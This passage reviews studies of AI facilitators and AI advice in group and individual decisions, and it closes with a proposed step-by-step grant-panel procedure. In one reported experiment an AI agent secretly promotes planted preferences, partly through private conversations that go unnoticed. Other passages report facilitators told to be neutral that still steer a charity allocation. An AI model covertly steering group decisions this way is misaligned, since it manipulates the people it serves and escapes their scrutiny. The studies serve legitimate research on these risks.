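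Part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers defined success. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. If 60% of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous, and 32.6% of all groups without one were both unanimous and right, then about 54% of their unanimous votes were right. Four times the odds would raise unanimity to about 86%. Even if a facilitator made unanimous votes no more likely to be right, the success rate would rise to about 47% (0.86 × 0.54). Under these assumptions, more than half the improvement would come from getting the last member to agree. A committee that decides by majority vote would not benefit from this part.

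Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned more of the six private facts about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator (2.3 compared with 1.7). Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they made just as many correct decisions as groups with a shared one. They also repeated facts that everyone already knew about half as often. The facilitators therefore probably helped in other ways besides getting members to share private facts.

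The shared facilitator's instructions listed the criteria on which each member had private information, so it could ask the person who had seen the funding ratings about funding. An AI on a real committee might not have such a list. Someone would have to provide one, much as Sunstein and Hastie advise leaders to announce who knows about what. No one could have listed Omar's fact about the batteries in advance, but the AI's instructions could at least have identified him as the engineer.

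Members with a private facilitator still spoke for themselves, which may be why it avoided the problems of the system tested by Lee and colleagues, in which the AI posted a junior member's objections as its own. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, 2026) concludes that AI should help a group reflect instead of taking over its members' responsibility. Even so, participants preferred the shared facilitator to the private one on seven of eight measures. One person with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

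### Giving the AI the facts

An AI that already has the relevant facts doesn't need to ask for them. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested this with 215 students in 81 teams, who met face to face to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Members spent ten minutes memorising partial profiles, then had up to 30 minutes to discuss the candidates without notes.

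Some teams consisted of three people without AI. Others included Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that they could consult on a laptop. Alex either joined three people and had all 40 facts, or replaced the third person and had only that person's profile, which led it to recommend a wrong candidate. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but did not reveal how much information it had.

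| | Three people | Three people and an AI with all the facts | Two people and an AI with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |

The AI with all the facts helped greatly. Of the 22 teams that got it to list all its facts, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the other six. But this AI didn't draw anything out of the members, because it already had all their information. It also recommended the right person and could repeat any fact that they had forgotten. A company could build such a system only for decisions where the relevant information is already on file.

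The AI with some of the facts is closer to what most committees would have. Teams that worked with it discussed more information than the all-human teams but did not make better choices. They discussed the AI's unshared facts about three times as intensively as the all-human teams discussed the same facts. Yet in all eight teams that chose Gamma, at least one member had favoured Gamma from the start. No team combined the AI's facts with its own to find a candidate that neither person had preferred.

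Zercher and colleagues think these teams distrusted the AI because nobody could confirm what it told them. When Alex had all the facts, at least one member could recognise each of them. When it had only some, neither teammate had seen its most useful facts, and members questioned its answers more often and trusted it less. However, this version of Alex also gave bad advice, which teams were right to reject, and they may have discounted its accurate facts as a result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the AI report its facts without recommending anyone. It might also help if the AI disclosed that it had only part of the information, which the teams had to work out for themselves.

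The comparison is not perfectly even, because the teams whose AI had only some of the facts included two people instead of three. There were also fewer than 30 teams of each kind. Still, as in the study by Alsobay and colleagues, groups heard more of the relevant facts but largely kept their initial preferences.

### Feeling included

People may like an AI facilitator even if it has little effect on who speaks. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, June 2026) reports two experiments by Google DeepMind researchers in which 879 people, in groups of three, helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute chats, each about a different set of three charities. Before and after each chat, members stated how they would split the money. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donations.

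The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all with the same short instructions. The second, with 675 people, compared having no facilitator with two versions of Gemini, one that summarised the discussion and one that watched for problems such as uneven participation and agreement without reasons.

Agreement did not rise significantly more with either version of the facilitator than without one. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rose by 28.9 points during chats without a facilitator, 31.8 with the facilitator that summarised and 26.4 with the one that watched for problems. There was little room for a larger rise, because the typical group without a facilitator already finished in complete agreement.

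Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. The other measures did not support this. On a five-point scale, participants rated how well the group had heard and understood them at an average of 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. With a facilitator, they divided turns no more evenly and took slightly fewer. In the first experiment, Gemini wrote about 540 words per chat, while the three people together wrote 116. Participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku, which wrote less than half as much as either and left people slightly more room to talk. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", although the ratings were so high without a facilitator that they could hardly have risen.

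The facilitators also influenced where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with a facilitator that watched for problems, and 3.8 points less with one that summarised, than with no facilitator. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but both differences remain statistically significant after correcting for testing nine charities under two facilitators. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave more weight to splits that members had proposed, including extreme ones, by repeating them. The results show that a facilitator can influence a decision even when it is instructed to be neutral, but not whether the money was better or worse spent, because the task had no right answer.

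In one chat from the first experiment, all three members preferred two animal charities to one that houses orphans. One suggested giving the orphans 20%, and another suggested giving them 0% but offered to change. Gemini repeated both proposals and asked whether there was any reason to include the orphans. It then proposed giving each animal charity 50% and the orphans nothing, and asked each member in turn to confirm. The group agreed unanimously in under three minutes without anyone arguing for the orphans, and one member later wrote that they were proud of the group.

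Even the version that watched for problems did little to reopen such agreements. It detected premature or unexplained agreement 636 times, but chose to ask for members' reasons in only 63 of those cases. In 525, it chose to check whether members really agreed, which a group can easily confirm even if it has agreed too soon.

These experiments can't show whether an AI would uncover hidden facts, because all members had the same information about the charities. They do suggest that an organisation shouldn't judge a facilitator by whether people enjoyed the meeting or felt that everyone took part.

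### Strong agreement on the AI's terms

An AI can influence a group without having a special role. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play as ordinary participants in a naming game. Each group had 24 players, who all saw the same abstract shape made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the players formed random pairs, and each wrote a sentence describing the shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned money based on how similar the two sentences were. People knew that some players might be AI agents but not how many.

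| Share of AI agents | Human players | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

The last column shows the average similarity of the players' final descriptions, where 1 means they were the same. Agreement was about equally strong with 12.5% and 75% agents, but the groups agreed on different kinds of description. With few agents, the final descriptions compared the shape to something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 75% agents, they listed its parts, using words such as "triangle" and "square". In those groups, the ideas that lasted had all spread mainly through the agents.

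The agents had this influence because they were copies of one model, so their descriptions were similar before the game began, and because they changed those descriptions less than people did. People who tried to match their partners kept seeing the same wording. The six people in the group with 75% agents said they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with 12.5% agents did, even though they had helped establish it.

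Chen and colleagues report that in the group with 33.3% agents, the agents' adjusted share of the final vocabulary was 60.7%. The adjustment accounts for the number of agents and people, so 50% would mean that both contributed in proportion to their numbers. Without it, the agents' share would be roughly 44%, still well above a third.

The exact percentages may not be reliable, because the number of participants implies only one group for each share of agents, so an unusual group could account for any single row. The weak agreement at 33.3% is better supported, since it also appeared in two further groups whose agents were told either to imitate their partners or to stick to their own wording. It disappeared when the researchers used a smaller model, whose descriptions varied more from round to round.

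Agreement is evidence of a good process only if good processes produce it more often than bad ones. Suppose half of all committees examine the evidence properly, and 80% of these end up unanimous. The other half adopt the AI's view without examining the evidence properly, and 95% of these end up unanimous. Learning that a committee was unanimous then lowers the chance that it examined the evidence properly from 50% to 46%. AI agents may agree more readily than people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that 51% of human groups in which everyone spoke finished with identical answers, whether right or wrong. When groups of AI agents replayed those discussions, 85% or 96% finished with identical answers, depending on the type of agent.

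The naming game is only indirect evidence about group decisions. Its players had no facts to pool and no right answer to find, and they earned money for matching one another, so it made sense to adopt the most common wording. A hiring panel that simply adopted the most common view would be failing at its job. Panel members also talk to the same few colleagues throughout and can ask for reasons, whereas the players exchanged single sentences with a different partner each round. Still, the game shows how easily a group can pick up a shared vocabulary from AI. A panel that adopts an AI's terms for what makes a good candidate may find some objections harder to express.

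Chen and colleagues suggest that a moderate share of AI agents could help groups avoid groupthink in brainstorming by delaying agreement. But the groups with moderate shares disagreed because people and agents kept using different words, and people can disagree in that way without considering an alternative or a doubt.

### From the experiments to a real panel

| Study | Task | AI's role | Information shared | Decision quality | Who shaped the outcome |
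|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | Choose a host city | Facilitator without facts | 2.9 more facts out of 30 | No significant change | Mainly members' first preferences |
| *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* | Choose a professor | Facilitator that knew which criteria members had seen | More private facts with a shared facilitator | Correct unanimous votes rose from 33% to 57% | Members, perhaps helped by the AI's tallies |
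| Zercher and colleagues, AI with all the facts | Choose a pilot | Team member | Unshared facts mentioned rose from 39% to 79% | Correct choices rose from 28% to 68% | Mainly the AI |
| Zercher and colleagues, AI with some of the facts | Choose a pilot | Team member | Unshared facts mentioned rose from 39% to 58% | No significant change | Mainly members' first preferences |
| Parisi and colleagues | Divide money among charities | Facilitator | Everyone had the same information | No right answer | Members, with some steering by the AI |
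| Chen and colleagues | Describe a shape | Ordinary player | No facts to share | No right answer | People at 12.5% agents, agents at 75% |

Members of the hidden-profile groups had little reason to hide anything, because they were mostly strangers or students who would share a reward for a correct answer, or at least had nothing to lose by speaking. A reminder can be enough for people who have only forgotten a fact or not yet mentioned it. But Ruth might keep quiet about the supplier because she doesn't want to contradict Nadia. If an AI called on her in front of the panel, she could say she had nothing to add. A private question would let her decide whether to speak, but she would still have to contradict Nadia if she did. Researchers could test this by giving one member of each group a reason to withhold a fact, then comparing public questions, private questions and no questions.

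If Omar does mention the batteries, the panel still has to believe him. Nadia and Ruth have never heard this explanation, so they might discount it, as the student teams seem to have discounted facts that only the AI had. The AI could help by checking a member's claim instead of supplying new facts. It could search for the report on the earlier trials and show the panel the passage about the batteries. None of these experiments tested an AI in that role, but it would address the problem in the host-city task, where the facilitator failed because groups heard the right facts and did not act on them.

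## Should members judge before they see the AI's explanation?

If Omar reads the AI's reasons for rejection first, he may focus on the unsigned contract and the team's inexperience and decide that his point about the batteries isn't worth raising with the grant panel. Writing down his own view first would preserve the point, but he may then defend what he wrote even if the AI has found a real problem with the project.

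### Anchoring and the value of a first answer

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to an initial reference point. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) explain that AI advice can become this reference point when people see it alongside the case.

One way to measure the pull of advice is to calculate how far it moves someone from their first estimate:

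weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved half of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, the average weight was 0.51. The experts' own first estimates influenced their final ones slightly more than the AI's did, but this difference almost disappeared under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two estimates is often better than either, but it is a mistake when people move just as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

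Advice can also make people less willing to admit that they are unsure. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 876 people could decline to answer questions. Automatically displayed AI advice reduced the share of questions they declined by about 33 percentage points and reduced accuracy by 20 points, or by about 13 when more was at stake. These people worked alone, but the result suggests that a panel should ask members about their doubts before showing them the AI's recommendation.

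First answers also preserve evidence that could give the panel reason to doubt the AI. Suppose again that the AI and each of the three members are right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and that the AI recommends rejection. A panel that adopts the AI's view is 70% likely to be right. But if the members had voted privately beforehand and two had favoured funding, the AI's vote would make it two votes on each side, and rejection would be only 50% likely to be right. If all three had favoured funding, the figure would be about 16%.

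The votes may also show a doubter that someone else has doubts. If Ruth and Omar both favour funding, each can see that the other does too before deciding whether to keep quiet.

### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

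Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals.

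Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three cognitive forcing designs, which required them to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
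| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. On the meals the AI got wrong, people given cognitive forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted whether people chose the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

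People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system more, so a committee that chose the most pleasant design might become less careful. On the full task, the forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and on a panel these may be the members who would have checked the AI anyway.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between answering first, waiting for advice, and asking for it, and they mostly reported the three designs together. Their experiment therefore can't show whether answering first is better than the other two.

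### What happens when people answer first

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested the separate effect of answering before seeing the AI's advice. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and proposed calling on students at random.

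The main comparison involved 148 trainees. Half the recommendations they saw matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained a plausible mistake.

| | Answered before seeing the AI | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both the AI's wrong plan and its wrong reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Answering first strongly protected against bad advice, and the small loss with good advice could be due to chance. But the experiment was not designed to show that the two orders work equally well when the AI is right, and Yan's confidence interval is compatible with a loss of roughly 12 percentage points.

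That uncertainty matters if the AI is usually right. If the observed differences are accurate, answering first would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. If the true loss when the AI is right were 12 points, that threshold would fall to about 57%.

Other evidence suggests that delaying advice doesn't always help. Kokje and colleagues asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one experiment, 80 people could choose when to see the AI's answer. They asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs and usually followed it when they did. Overall, they were no more accurate than when the answer appeared automatically.

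In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. When they saw it, they changed their minds 44% of the time. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from their accuracy when the AI's answer appeared with every pair.

With this design, in about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so they saw no advice and had no prompt to reconsider. People were better at resisting wrong advice when they saw it, but because of these shared mistakes, they agreed with the AI's errors more often overall. A panel should therefore examine the explanation even when every member has voted the same way as the AI.

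### Whether the group should also talk first

Having members write down private answers before they see the AI's advice is a different safeguard from having the group discuss the question first. A person can quietly change a private answer, but a group that has argued its way to a decision may find it harder to reopen the question.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared individuals with teams that talked before or after seeing AI advice. The participants were master's students, 22 working alone and the rest in teams of four. They solved 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that gave an answer and a reason. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles (68.4%), including the first nine, which gave participants time to start trusting it before it made a mistake.

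For each puzzle, everyone first had a minute to answer privately and rate their confidence. Individuals then had two minutes with the AI. Some teams discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer, and then had another minute to consider the AI's advice. Other teams saw the advice before talking and had two minutes to discuss it.

| | Individuals | Teams that talked first | Teams that saw the AI first |
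|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers, combined by confidence | – | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| Group answer before AI advice | – | 57.9% | – |
| Final answer | 69.1% | 75.0% | 78.9% |

Teams that talked first and teams that saw the AI first both finished more accurate than the AI alone, but not significantly so. The teams that saw the AI first finished slightly more accurate than the others, but they had also started ahead. The study had too few teams to tell which order was better. The paper reports six, although its error counts and test statistics fit seven (four that talked first and three that saw the AI first).

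Natali and colleagues also measured how often participants abandoned a right answer after wrong advice, and how often they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. They show the results in a chart without exact figures. Wrong advice misled team members less often than it misled individuals, while both groups rejected correct advice at similar rates. Teams that talked first were misled less often than other teams but rejected correct advice more often.

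One would expect this trade-off if discussion makes a group commit to its answer. Natali and colleagues suspect that talking first may entrench groupthink and lead the group to discount the AI's advice. But the teams that talked first also had only half as long to consider the advice. The researchers also compared the final answers with different starting points, using the group's agreed answer in one case and the combined private answers in the other.

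Natali and colleagues call discussion with peers the most powerful aid to performance, but their error counts don't clearly support this. In the teams that talked first, discussion reduced total errors from 38 to 32, and the AI's advice then reduced them to about 19. Some of the second reduction may have come from the extra minute of discussion.

All the teams had recorded private answers, so the experiment can't show what effect those answers had. It does give a reason not to ask for a group decision before the AI's advice appears. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes other team studies in which a chatbot that supplied relevant facts improved information sharing and decisions most when it did so early in the discussion.

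### Seeing the AI together or alone

Members could also consult the AI privately before they meet. This would spare them from disagreeing with it in public, but their colleagues would not see how it had influenced them.

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. The pairs held three video discussions about a fictional school: what pizzas to serve at a celebration, what to include in a course on global citizenship, and which spaces to prioritise in a school on Mars. An AI agent called Lisa took part by voice. The researchers had secretly given it a preference to promote in each discussion.

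Each pair used three layouts. In one, Lisa sat at a virtual table with them and could speak at any time. In another, it stayed at the edge until someone invited it in. In the third, each person could talk to it in a private room and then return to their partner.

When Lisa was at the table, the pairs questioned its suggestions and pointed out its biases together. But they were more polite than they wanted to be because their partner was watching. One participant explained, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans". The pairs often asked for Lisa's opinion even after they had agreed, which gave it another chance to promote the option it favored. Placing it at the edge made little lasting difference, because most pairs invited it in early and kept it in.

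In private, people rarely argued with Lisa. It typically praised their idea and added its own preference, which they took as support. One pair had agreed to focus the course on cultural experiences. After their private conversations with Lisa, one member returned with its suggestion to connect a Japanese tea ceremony with trade routes, and trade then shaped the rest of the discussion. Other participants used the private room to prepare arguments against their partner and reported only the parts of Lisa's answers that helped their side.

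People rated Lisa's influence on the final decision about equally in all three layouts. This fits Johnson and colleagues' view that private influence went unnoticed, but it could also mean that the layouts made no real difference to Lisa's influence. The tasks had no right answers, and a pair has no majority to pressure a lone dissenter. Still, the experiment gives a panel a reason to read the AI's explanation together, so that everyone knows its content and can see who is repeating it.

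People may overlook an AI's influence on them even when they distrust the AI. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied where online shops place AI summaries of customer reviews. In the study, 278 individual shoppers rated four products for a friend, first from the description and then after seeing an AI summary and four customer reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. The summary moved ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews' effect was about the same in either position.

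The summaries influenced shoppers more than the reviews did in about 27% of cases, but shoppers ranked the summaries as more helpful in only 16%. Choosing a camera or a dog leash alone is very different from deciding on a grant with colleagues, and neither the summaries nor the reviews were right or wrong. If the same effect occurs in panels, however, members should read the application before the AI's account of it.

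### Keeping human and AI judgements separate

Recording a first answer doesn't help much if people can't tell when to change it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond AI advice* that this is the main weakness of the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and a person decides. People ignore a lot of good advice and accept some bad advice, and relying on an AI may also erode their skills.

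Their alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, is essentially the displacement procedure of Cabitza and colleagues. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If the two disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They simulated the procedure by pairing people's unaided answers, then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received AI advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. They also compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or other extra information. It did better than 11 of these, about as well as two and worse than three. The three that did better than the procedure all involved fake hotel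 reviews, which people could barely identify without help.

The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The AI was right in about 21 of every 100 cases and the person in about 13. The table shows how many of these each procedure got right.

| | AI right (21 cases) | Person right (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees the advice and decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
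| A second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |

People who first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice from the AI adopted it in only 34% of cases. Critics of answering first worry about this stubbornness. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of these cases.

But the tree was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. People who saw wrong advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Cases that misled the AI often misled people too. The tree still improved overall accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that cares most about catching the AI's errors might reasonably prefer the ordinary arrangement.

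The procedure also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and Berger and colleagues did not test it in live groups. Skipping discussion may do little harm for questions such as whether a video is fake, but the grant panel would miss what Omar and Ruth know.

### One meeting, step by step

Panel members could first judge independently and still have a discussion. Suppose Nadia, Omar and Ruth have each read the grant application but not the AI's assessment.

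1. *Private votes.* Each writes down a decision, a confidence level and the main reasons, including anything they know that isn't in the application. Nadia votes to reject, with 70% confidence. Ruth also votes to reject, with 55% confidence, because the earlier trials failed, but notes that the supplier always delivers. Omar votes to fund and mentions the batteries. Neither their colleagues nor the AI can see these notes yet.
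2. *Recommendation.* The panel's secretary shows the three votes and the AI's recommendation to reject at the same moment. Everyone can see that one member disagrees, and nobody has voted to please Nadia or match the AI.
3. *Explanation.* The AI's evidence for and against funding appears on a shared screen, and the members read it in silence. They would do this even if all three had voted to reject.
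4. *Objections.* Each member reads out any facts from their notes that aren't on the screen, with Nadia going last. Omar explains the batteries and Ruth describes the supplier. Each then names the best point against their own first vote, and Omar admits that he hadn't considered the team's inexperience. If nobody has challenged the AI, an assigned objector does so.
5. *Second vote.* The members vote privately again and write down what, if anything, changed their minds. Ruth now votes to fund and cites the batteries. Omar hasn't changed his vote, and neither has Nadia, so the panel funds the project by two votes to one.

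The decision may still be wrong, but the panel can see that Ruth changed her mind because of a fact from Omar. If Omar had switched to rejection and written only "the AI seems sure", his colleagues would have a reason to keep talking.

No experiment has tested this whole sequence. The evidence for its parts varies:

| Step | Evidence from groups | Evidence from individuals | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
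| Private votes | None that isolates their effect; all the teams in the experiment by Natali and colleagues recorded them | Yan found less copying of wrong advice | Written votes preserve dissent |
| Recommendation | Too few teams to show whether groups should see it before or after talking | Wang and colleagues found that AI summaries had less influence after the reviews | Showing all the votes at once prevents a cascade |
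| Explanation | Pairs questioned the AI more openly together, as Johnson and colleagues observed | Mixed results for evidence on both sides; Kokje and colleagues found that shared mistakes escape notice when advice appears only after disagreement | Reading in silence stops the first speaker from framing the explanation |
| Objections | *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* found more correct decisions when an AI summarised, prompted quiet members and objected | None needed for the main point, which concerns discussion | Naming a point against one's own vote may reduce stubbornness |
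| Second vote | Schmude and colleagues found gaps between group decisions and private ballots | People often keep a wrong first answer, as Berger and colleagues found | Giving a reason for a change shows whether a new fact caused it |

Hiding the first votes from the AI is a precaution based on a trial with doctors, *From Tool to Teammate*. The AI was explicitly told to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the researchers saw signs that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. If the grant AI could read Nadia's vote, its recommendation might partly repeat her opinion.

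The fourth step is the least certain, because it may not overcome people's attachment to their first answers. Asking for a confidence level may help, because Ruth can move from 55% without admitting that she was badly wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* also stresses that an initial position is not the truth, and a chair could say this before the first vote. Researchers could test the problem by giving panels the same good and bad recommendations, with and without private first votes, and counting how often each panel corrected its mistakes.

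The extra votes need not take long. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), groups of three without AI answered 42 medical questions privately, then discussed them and gave final answers. The private phase took a median of 33 minutes and the discussion phase 51, or about two minutes per question for both. A grant application would take longer, so a panel with hundreds of them might discuss only those on which members disagree with each other or with the AI. It should also discuss a random sample of the unanimous ones, because a mistake shared by the members and the AI would otherwise go unnoticed.
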